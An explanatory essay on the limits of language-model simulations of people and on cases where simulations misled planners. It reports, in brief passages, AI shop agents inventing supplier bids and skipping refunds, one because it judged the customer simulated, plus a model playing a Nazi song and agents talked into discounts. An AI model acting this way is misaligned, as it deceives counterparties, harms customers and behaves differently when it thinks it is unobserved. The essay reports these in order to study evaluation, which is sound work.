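A live test would also need many trades, because ordinary price movements hide small savings. Suppose the cost of an order has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the order's value, and a new policy saves 0.01%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual significance level, a firm would need about 39,000 orders with each policy. A large broker could run that test on its normal business, but a university team would find it very expensive.

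## Can language models stand in for people and societies?

Language models can predict many of a person's survey answers, but they are much less reliable at telling similar people apart, reproducing the variety of a population, or predicting what people do as a group. These limits matter for any agent whose plans depend on people. For example, a shop's agent has to predict how customers will respond to a discount before offering it. Li and colleagues count the human user, alongside software, as part of the world that such an agent has to model.

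A simulation of customers can be right about each customer's answers, the spread of answers across all customers, or what happens when customers influence one another. It can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, a simulation that gave each customer's answers to a different customer would reproduce the spread exactly but predict individual customers badly.

### A thousand interviewed people

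For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours about their lives and views on social issues. To simulate a person, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The simulated people chose the same answer as the real ones 68.85% of the time. But people don't always agree with themselves either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues used that figure as the standard:

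$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85.$$

The simulation matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own answers, so 85% is not the share of answers it got right. On the same scale, random guessing scores 33%. A simulation given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 percentage points.

In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the simulations' average error was about the same with the interview as with the four demographic facts. A later version of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5, found that adding survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy on the General Social Survey by about three percentage points. In the games, though, the simulations still did no better than predicting the average choice for everybody. This matters for a shop, because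 buying something is more like the games than like the survey.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A *digital twin* of a person is a language model that has been given detailed information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this technique more broadly. They built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and background. In 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation.

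| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the answers were. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, it is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Using the 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over using the demographic facts. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak.

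Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. They compared a person's answers with the simulated ones across many questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across many people. Suppose two customers rate three statements from 1 to 7, and a simulation gives the same answers for both:

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Simulated answer for both |
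|---|---|---|---|
| I like free delivery | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| I would buy this product | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| I would pay for gift wrapping | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Across the three statements, the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.99 with both Ann's answers and Ben's. But they don't show that Ann is more likely than Ben to buy the product, which is what the shop wants to know.

The questions also differed. Park and colleagues used a famous survey and published experiments, which a language model may have read about in training. Peng and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The second result is more relevant to companies, which usually want to know about a new product or policy.

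Better models didn't solve the problem. The twins in the table ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, but the highest average correlation from any version was 0.23.

### Populations with too little variety

A shop that only needs to know how many units it will sell can mispredict individual customers as long as the errors cancel out. Some results on predicting groups are encouraging. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how groups of Europeans will answer surveys. On questions left out of its training, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the predicted distribution to match the real one, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. In a separate test, the simulator got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time,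 and the statistical model did so 76.8% of the time.

However, all these questions came from families of surveys that the simulator had trained on. On a set of new questions, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen only a few examples.

Simulated populations often vary too little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins' average answer was also off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking only ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce this error, because they share the same bias.

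Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this tendency the "average persona". They reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate societies. Fewer than half checked how much the simulated people varied, and most of those found less variety than among real people. In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked other numbers much less often than people did.

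A simulation with too little variety can give a badly wrong forecast even when its average is right. Suppose the most that customers would pay for a product follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. A simulation has the same average but only 70% of the spread, the share Park and colleagues found in their later version for survey answers simulated from demographics alone. At a price of 12, 25% of real customers would buy, compared with 17% of simulated ones. At 15, the figures are 4.8% and 0.9%, so a shop using the simulation to plan a premium version at that price would underestimate its number of buyers by more than four-fifths.

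Simulated people's opinions also match their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among Park and colleagues' participants, compared with 0.57 in the simulation based on demographics and 0.38 in the one based on interviews and surveys. A campaign that tested its messages on simulated voters like these would find too few people with mixed views, who may be the ones it most needs to persuade.

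### When people influence one another

Variety matters even more when people react to each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person acts once enough others have. Suppose 100 customers are considering a new gadget. The first will buy it unprompted, the second after one person has bought it, the third after two, and so on, with the last buying after 99. The first purchase triggers the second, which triggers the third, until all 100 have bought it.

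Now suppose the second customer waits for two buyers instead of one. The first customer buys the gadget and nobody follows, so sales fall from 100 to 1. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey would detect. If every simulated customer has the average threshold, nobody buys.

Unrealistic individuals can also produce a realistic group, so the realism of the individuals is a poor guide to the realism of the group. Wu and colleagues point to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people who follow one simple rule about their neighbours end up in separate neighbourhoods.

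Many studies have nevertheless tested mainly whether the simulated individuals seem believable. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a small simulated town whose residents were language models with memories and daily plans. In one test, the researchers asked residents questions such as what they would be doing at ten the next morning. A hundred people compared answers from four versions of the system and a human writer. This comparison can show which version sounds most convincing, but it doesn't compare the town with a real one.

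Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, cite a 2025 review that found a similar reliance on believability in recent work. They explain the weakness of this reliance with an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks with logarithmic markings can multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks would be useless for predicting which mistakes a tired person makes. A simulated society that reproduces a known pattern can have the same weakness, as simulated markets with realistic prices do.

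### The same person in a different format

If a simulation captures something real about people, its conclusions shouldn't depend on how the programmer laid out the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulations, running each version 30 times.

In the first simulation, two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network, and the researchers measured how often agents interacted with others on their own side. The table shows results for GPT-5.2.

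| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | |
| Each player's description is a bullet list instead of a paragraph | Cooperation falls by 76 percentage points |
| The instructions use moral language | Cooperation rises |
| The record of earlier rounds has a different format | Cooperation mostly changes by less than 10 points |
| **Social network** | |
| Agents start with slightly more links to others who agree with them | Same-side interactions rise from 46% to 54% |
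| The feed shows ten posts instead of five | Same-side interactions rise from 54% to 57% |
| Agents have a different memory length or activity level | No significant change |

The first result is the most worrying, because both descriptions had the same meaning, that the player was strategic and wanted to maximise its own score. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the model. The same change of format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have made the simulation look safe.

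The network results are less of a problem, because real networks differ in how many like-minded people they connect, and a good simulation should respond to those differences. Ye and colleagues recommend using such results to say where a conclusion holds, and treating sensitivity to formatting as a flaw. They would require modest checks when a study only explores ideas and the strictest checks when it recommends a policy.

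An audit can show that a conclusion is unreliable, but a conclusion that passes can still be false. DeepSeek-V3.2's players were consistent across formats, but we can't infer from that how often people would cooperate.

### Customers who are too easy to help

Companies also test and train customer-service agents on simulated people, usually chatbots told to play the customer. But developers train chatbots to be clear, polite and helpful, while real customers are often unclear, rude and unhelpful.

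Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test. The service agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

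The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to provide a name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They also complained less when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues didn't train an agent with simulated customers, but one that practised only with them would get little experience of asking for missing details.

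The reward can be wrong too. τ-bench scores a task as a success or failure by checking the final database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some raters may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong record, so their ratings aren't always the better measure. But an agent trained on the database check alone could learn to pass it while leaving customers dissatisfied.

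One remedy is to train a model specifically to act like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b to write the person's side of a conversation, using about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. When GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant, the assistant scored 74.6% on a set of coding and mathematics problems. The score fell to 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user.

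Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. UserLM-8b did resemble people in some respects, such as varying its wording and knowing when to end a conversation. But no people attempted the same problems, so the study doesn't show which score was closer to the truth. Zhou and colleagues later compared UserLM-8b with people on an index of similarity to human users. It scored 62 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model scored 76 and people compared with each other scored 93. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with such models to poor instruction-following. A simulated user that muddles the request makes the assistant's job harder, so a lower score isn't necessarily more realistic.

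Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A company therefore can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed number of points.

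### Pilots, hypotheses and real records

Simulated people can still be useful even if most of these criticisms are correct. The simplest use is a cheap pilot study. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing many agents on simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check that the agents' ranking holds.

Simulations can pilot experiments in a similar way. Park and colleagues' later version simulated five published experiments, and the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. A shop with ten ideas for a promotion could use such a simulation to choose three to try on customers, although five experiments are limited evidence.

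The shop shouldn't use the simulation to decide how many customers to include in the trial. Even with interviews and surveys, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. The number of people a trial needs is proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the effect size, so if the shop planned for an effect 4.9 times too large, it would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the customers it needed.

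Simulations can also suggest hypotheses. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated companies that compete on published tests of AI models. Language models play the companies, funders and regulators, while fixed rules govern the 51 groups of consumers. Keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to consumers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further apart on a few. Dave and colleagues present this as an idea to investigate, not a prediction. The idea could be useful even if the simulation is wrong, because researchers can look for the same pattern in real tests.

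Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, make a similar distinction. They consider language-model agents valuable in educational games and defensible for exploring ideas if the results pass basic checks. To explain why something happens, they would use these agents only inside a model with explicit rules. They think current methods cannot support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

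The most ambitious reply is to build simulations from real records. Park and colleagues' later results support this for individuals. Compared with using demographics alone, adding interviews and survey answers typically cut the error by about half across eight measures of distortion, including missing variety and exaggerated effects. It didn't reduce the tendency to choose too rationally in the economic games.

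*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole societies. The system bases its simulated people on surveys and censuses, its places on maps, and its social ties on recorded networks. In three case studies, each kind of real data brought the simulation closer to what had happened. The system also scored best on 193 simulation-building tasks. Those scores measure whether a program runs, whether it follows the request, and how plausible a language model rates its results, so only the case studies compare the simulations with reality.

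## When have simulations misled planners, and what would have warned them?

The four cases in this section come from shopkeeping, trading, banking and fishing. Each simulation fitted the evidence its users looked at but depended on an assumption they had not tested. In every case, a check available at the time would have exposed at least part of the problem.

### A shopkeeper whose customers could not haggle

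Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. In the original version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It emails simulated suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. A formula calculates customer purchases from each product's normal price, normal sales and price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% above the normal price cuts sales by 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

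Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its results varied widely, and in one run the agent treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closed, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Employees messaged the agent and talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When they began asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the largest drop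 in the shop's value came from cubes sold at a loss. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

The simulated customers were a formula that responded only to prices and products. They never asked for discounts, so the benchmark didn't test how the agent would handle such requests. Anthropic ran the shop as an experiment and didn't rely on the benchmark, but a company that had relied on it might well have let the agent set discounts unsupervised. A few colleagues would have revealed the weakness by spending an afternoon trying to get free snacks from the agent.

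The shop improved in its second phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Newer models ran it, the inventory system showed what each item had cost, and the agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, partly because customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. An AI "chief executive" added to supervise Claudius was less useful. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts.

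The system faced a tougher test when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters use it. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Simulated scores have kept rising since. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in 2026, partly by inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn far more, $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

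Andon Labs has meanwhile moved on to larger real businesses, with worse results.

| Business | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine, original version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $500 grew to $2,218 on average |
| Office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money |
| Office shops, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks |
| Simulated vending machine, 2026 record | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 on average after a year |
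| San Francisco store, March to June 2026 | Three Claude models in turn | About $100,000 fell to $66,612 |
| Stockholm café, to early June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lost about $6,000 before fixed costs |

The figures for the store and café come from Petersson (2026), a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*. Rent made up much of the store's loss, but sales were also poor. The store took in $17,194 from 512 sales and spent $15,744 running the AI models, which left $1,450 for stock, wages and rent. By September its balance had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7, one of the store's three models, ranked first on Vending-Bench 2 at the time of the talk.

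Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent running the café ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which was harder to fool, but the café still couldn't make a profit in November. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

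These businesses differ too much from a vending machine for their results to be compared fairly with the simulated scores, and a good manager might also have lost money on that store. But the original benchmark barely included the store's main difficulties, which were attracting customers and choosing a range of goods that would earn enough to cover the rent. In the benchmark, demand was given and the only fixed cost was $2 a day.

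### Trading rules that fit by chance

Investors often test a trading rule in a backtest, which simulates the rule on past prices. They usually try many versions and keep the one that scores best. If they then treat that score as a fair estimate of future performance, they ignore how many versions they tried to get it.

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu worked out the size of this mistake in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. Investors generally consider a ratio of 1 good. A worthless rule has a true ratio of 0, but chance moves its measured ratio up or down by about $1/\sqrt{y}$ on $y$ years of data. If an investor tries $N$ unrelated worthless rules, the best one can be expected to score about

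$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,Z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,Z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)}{\sqrt{y}}.$$

Here $Z(p)$ is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability $p$, $e$ is about 2.718 and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. On five years of data, the formula gives these results:

| Worthless rules tried | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
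| 1,000 | 1.5 |

So after only 45 independent attempts, an investor should expect to find a worthless rule that looks good. Five buying prices, three selling prices and three holding periods already make 45 combinations. Similar versions of one rule tend to succeed and fail together, so these count as fewer than 45 independent attempts, but a computer can try thousands of combinations in minutes. An investor who wanted to try 1,000 unrelated rules without expecting a worthless one to score 1.0 would need more than ten years of data.

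Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the trade, how long to hold it, when to cut a loss, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although the prices contained no pattern.

Real trading rules have the same problem. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 rules written by users of the online trading platform Quantopian with their performance on later prices. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, and rules that users had backtested more often fell further short of their backtests.

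This is an example of the optimiser's curse, and the warning sign is the number of rules tried. An investor who keeps count can compare the best rule's result with what chance would produce from that many attempts, then test the rule once on data that wasn't used in the search. If the investor adjusts the rule and tests it again on the same reserved data, that data becomes part of the search too. The count can be hard to establish, because other people may have tried thousands of rules on the same prices and published only the ones that worked.

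### Funds that all sold at once

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums while the overall stock market moved fairly little. These funds held some shares and bet against others, so that the effects of a general rise or fall would cancel out. The returns were small, so the funds borrowed heavily to multiply them.

Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), reconstructed the episode by simulating a simple strategy of this kind, which buys shares that have just done badly and bets against those that have done well. It lost 6.85% over three days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth. A fund with four dollars of shares and four dollars of bets against shares for each dollar of its own money would have lost about 27% over those three days. Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund had sold in a hurry, perhaps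 to cover losses on mortgages elsewhere, and that its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, forcing some of them to sell too. They had no records of who sold what, so this is an inference, though the quick rebound supports it.

One of Goldman Sachs's funds lost about 30% in a week, and the bank and some outside investors put in $3 billion. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, told the Financial Times that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter, Humphrey and Woods, 2008) calculates that, under a bell curve, a single loss that large should occur about once in $10^{135}$ years. Viniar may have been speaking loosely, but if the bank's risk model did give such figures, several of these days in one week were overwhelming evidence that the model was wrong.

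A model can go far wrong by treating linked risks as independent. Suppose each of ten funds has a 1% chance of having to sell in a given week. If those risks are independent, the chance that all ten have to sell together is one in $10^{20}$. But if all ten borrow from the same bank, and there is a one in 200 chance that it demands its money back that week and forces them all to sell, the chance is at least one in 200. The records of a calm decade could fit both models equally well.

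Funds also lose more when they sell at the same time. Under the square-root law of market impact, a fund that sells 10% of a day's trading volume in an asset with 2% daily volatility moves the price by roughly 0.3%. Ten funds each selling that much move it by about 1%. A fund with eight dollars of positions per dollar of its own money loses 8% of that money if all its positions move 1% against it, which may be enough to force more sales.

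The damage came from the funds' decision to borrow so much. Khandani and Lo found that their simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. As such profits shrank, funds had to borrow more to keep up their returns. The shrinking profits were also a sign that many funds were making the same trades. A risk manager could have simulated a forced sale by all of them to see whether the fund would survive. The result would have been rough, because funds keep their holdings secret, but it would have been better than an estimate of once in $10^{135}$ years.

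### Cod that stayed easy to catch

After Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977, its government aimed to let fishing boats take about a fifth of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador each year. To set the quota, it needed to know how many cod there were. Scientists reconstructed the stock from the numbers and ages of fish caught, and they adjusted the most recent estimates using research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. For the trawlers, they assumed

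$$\text{catch per hour} = q \times \text{number of fish},$$

with $q$ constant. If that holds, a stock that falls by half also halves the catch rate.

But trawlers go where the fish are. Suppose the cod fill 100 patches of sea, then decline until they fill only ten, at the same density. Skippers who can find those ten patches will catch as much per hour as ever, while a survey at random locations would find 90% fewer fish. Rose and Kulka showed in *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries* (1999) that as the northern cod declined, the survivors crowded together and catch rates went up.

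The quotas were therefore far too high. If scientists estimate a stock at a million tonnes, a government that wants the fleet to take a fifth of it sets a quota of 200,000 tonnes. If the stock is really 400,000 tonnes, that quota lets the fleet take half. The stock then shrinks, but the trawlers' catch rate stays up, so the next quota is also too high.

There were warnings in the 1980s. Inshore fishermen, whose traps and nets stay in one place and can't follow the fish, complained of falling catches. Research surveys indicated a less healthy stock than the trawlers' catch rates did, though the surveys varied a lot from year to year. New assessments also kept lowering the estimates for earlier years, which shouldn't keep happening if a model's errors are random. Any of these warnings could have prompted scientists to redo the estimate without the trawlers' catch rates and see whether the quota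 still looked safe.

The government was slow to act on better estimates. In 1989, the scientists revised their estimate of the cod stock sharply downwards and calculated that meeting the government's own target would mean limiting the catch to 125,000 tonnes. The government, worried about jobs, allowed 235,000. By the time it closed the fishery in July 1992, spawning cod had fallen to a few percent of their numbers in the early 1960s. Around 30,000 people lost their work. The closure was supposed to last two years but lasted until 2024. Researchers still disagree about how much unusually cold water added to the damage.

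### Equations that are slightly wrong

The cod estimate failed because of a large error in one assumption. Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, show that a tiny error in an equation can be enough. Their example also involves fish. A forecaster models a pond in which $x$ is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. Next week's number, according to the model, is

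$$m = 4x(1-x).$$

The pond really follows a slightly different equation, which comes to $0.98m + 0.02m^2$. Starting from the same number of fish, the two never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. If both start at exactly 0.3, they develop as follows:

| Week | Model | Real pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
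| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The model looks excellent for six weeks. By week ten, it predicts that the pond is nearly empty when it is actually a third full, even though the forecaster knew the starting number exactly.

Giving probabilities does not always solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting number of fish only to within 0.0001, and runs thousands of rollouts from different values in that range. By week eight, all of them put the number between 0.42 and 0.48, so she announces that it will certainly be above 0.4. In the real pond, all of those starting values lead to a number below 0.38. Frigg and colleagues point out that somebody who knew the true probabilities could ruin anyone who took bets at odds based on ones like hers.

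Winsberg and Goodwin reply, in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016), that an example like this doesn't show how often real models behave so badly. They also stress that the damage depends on what someone wants to know, and the pond example supports this point. Over many years, the average number of fish is 0.5 in the model and about 0.4975 in the pond, a difference of half a percent. A forecaster who can't predict week ten could therefore still give good advice on how much fish food to buy for the year.

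Both sides can be right, since one describes what can happen and the other describes how much it matters for a given question. Hurricane forecasters can predict storm tracks several days ahead with imperfect equations, and they know this because they have checked thousands of forecasts. Only comparing the pond model's output with the real pond can show whether the model stays accurate for six weeks or sixty.

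### Testing a simulator before relying on it

The most direct test is to predict the effect of a change before making it. Suppose the shop's simulator predicts that cutting a price from 10 to 9 will raise weekly sales from 100 to between 120 and 140. The owner writes that range down, cuts the price for a few weeks, and compares. If sales reach only 105, the simulator is wrong about how customers behave, even if it fits last year's records well. Writing the range down first makes it harder to argue afterwards that 105 was roughly what the model predicted. The owner can also compare the simulator's prediction with a simple prediction that sales will stay at 100, which would have been closer in this case.

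Testing a model's forecast by making a change in the real system can be expensive or impossible, as it was for a forced sale by every hedge fund. But planners can often test a smaller change. For example, a fishery could close one area for a season and compare the recovery there with the model's forecast.

A second check is to run several policies both in the simulator and in reality, and see whether the rankings agree. These must include some that the simulator rates poorly, because if the shop tries only the winner, it never learns whether one of the others would have done better. Five policies are enough to be informative, since a random ranking would match the real order only once in 120 times. The backtests on Quantopian would have failed this test badly. Nobody has yet published such a test for Vending-Bench, which would require giving several models similar shops in similar places.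 The café's change from Gemini to GPT-5.5 is a poor substitute because, as Petersson acknowledges, only Gemini had to deal with the crowds and newspaper coverage of the opening.

Planners can also vary the assumptions and see whether the decision changes. This has the same purpose as the robustness audits of simulated societies, but the thing to watch is the choice of action. The cod quota is a good example, because scientists could have worked out the share of the stock taken under two readings of the catch rates:

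| Quota | If the stock is 1,000,000 tonnes | If the stock is 400,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tonnes | 20% | 50% |
| 80,000 tonnes | 8% | 20% |

The larger quota is the right choice under one assumption but would be ruinous under the other. The smaller quota is safe under both, though the fleet would catch 120,000 tonnes less fish in a good year. The table doesn't show which quota to choose, since jobs depend on that fish, but it would have shown planners that the decision depended entirely on the trawlers' catch rates. When every plausible assumption leads to the same action, there is little need to find out which is true. This check only covers assumptions that someone thinks of. A programmer who never imagined customers asking for discounts wouldn't have varied how often they ask.

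Finally, a plan should stay within the range of the data, or go beyond it in small steps. GPT-5.5 broke this rule at the Stockholm café. Asked to justify the opening hours, it analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were the best because there had been no sales at other times, when the café had always been closed. No simulator trained on those records could predict demand at eight in the evening, and the only way to find out is to stay open late for a few evenings. Similarly, if all the shop's past prices lie between 8 and 10 and the agent proposes 15, the shop's simulator can't predict demand at that price.

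Checking each quantity separately isn't enough, because the data may include a price and a season but not that price in that season. A shop that sells ice cream at full price in July but has always discounted it in January has no data on full-price sales in January.

An agent being tested in a simulator may recognise that it is in a simulation. In Vending-Bench, the Anthropic model Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customer was simulated anyway. It might have treated a real customer better, or it might have found another excuse. To make the simulation harder to detect, Andon Labs now copies a real business, including the agent's whole history, and simulates only what happens next. Petersson reports that the agents can't tell the difference in the first few turns. The copies also let the company repeat an event that happened only once. After Gemini, running a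 real radio station, had agreed to play a Nazi marching song, the company put the same request to four models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never.
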